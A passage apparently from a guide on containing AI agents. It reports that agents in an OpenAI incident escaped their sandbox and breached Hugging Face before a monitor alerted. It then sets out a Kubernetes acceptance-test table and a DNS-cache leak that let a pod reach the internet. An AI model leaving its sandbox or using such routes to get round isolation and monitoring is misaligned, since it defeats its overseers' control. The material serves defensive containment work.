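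OpenAI's own evidence for the expanded system is a replay of the July incident, in which the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. The replay is therefore weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a live run.

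ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also has agreements for outside work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI connects these agreements with its commitments under a White House accord. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the other three will study the models' behaviour and training. As ITPro describes it, none of this work directly tests the sandboxes or the network isolation.

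### An acceptance test for a new environment

Suppose an operator has set up the `agents` namespace with the corrected Job from the earlier example and gVisor, and allows outbound traffic only to a package mirror. Before the first agent runs there, the operator puts a marker file on the node and sets up a small web server on the internet, with its own domain and DNS server. To test from inside, the operator uses a pod made from the agent's template.

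| Method | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Run a scanner on the cluster | No failures, and a written reason for every remaining warning |
| Reading | List what the agent's service account may do | Nothing beyond the basic rights of every account |
| Reading | Submit a privileged pod as a trial request that starts nothing | The API server refuses it |
| Inside | Download a package from the mirror | Succeeds, which shows that the pod's network works |
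| Inside | Contact the operator's web server over IPv4 and IPv6 | No connection, and no entry in the server's log |
| Inside | Look up a new name in the operator's domain | No answer, and no query at the domain's DNS server |
| Inside | Contact the metadata service, the API server and another agent's pod | No connection |
| Inside | Upload a file to the mirror, then ask it for a page from the operator's web server | The mirror refuses both |
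| Inside | Look for the marker file, a service-account token, and keys in environment variables | None found |
| Inside | Write to a system directory, then to `/work` | The first fails and the second succeeds |
| Inside | Read the kernel version | It differs from the node's, because gVisor is active |
| Watching | Try the operator's web server again | An alert names the pod and reaches the person on call within minutes |
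| Watching | Have that person stop the run without asking anyone | The pod is gone and its mirror credential no longer works |
| Watching | Leave a second run alone | Kubernetes ends it after 30 minutes |

Suppose every check passes except the name lookup, which gets an answer even though the network policy is correct and the scanner found nothing wrong with it. Each node runs a DNS cache to speed up lookups. Network policies always let a pod contact its own node, so the pod could send its query to the cache, which forwarded it to the internet.

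The operator sets the cache on the agents' nodes to answer only queries for names inside the cluster. The operator then repeats all the tests on the list, because the change affects every pod on those nodes and could, for example, have broken the mirror's own lookups. The lookup of the domain now fails, its DNS server records no query, and the package download still works. The operator saves the tests as a script that runs every night and after every change to the cluster, because a cloud provider may upgrade a node without being asked.
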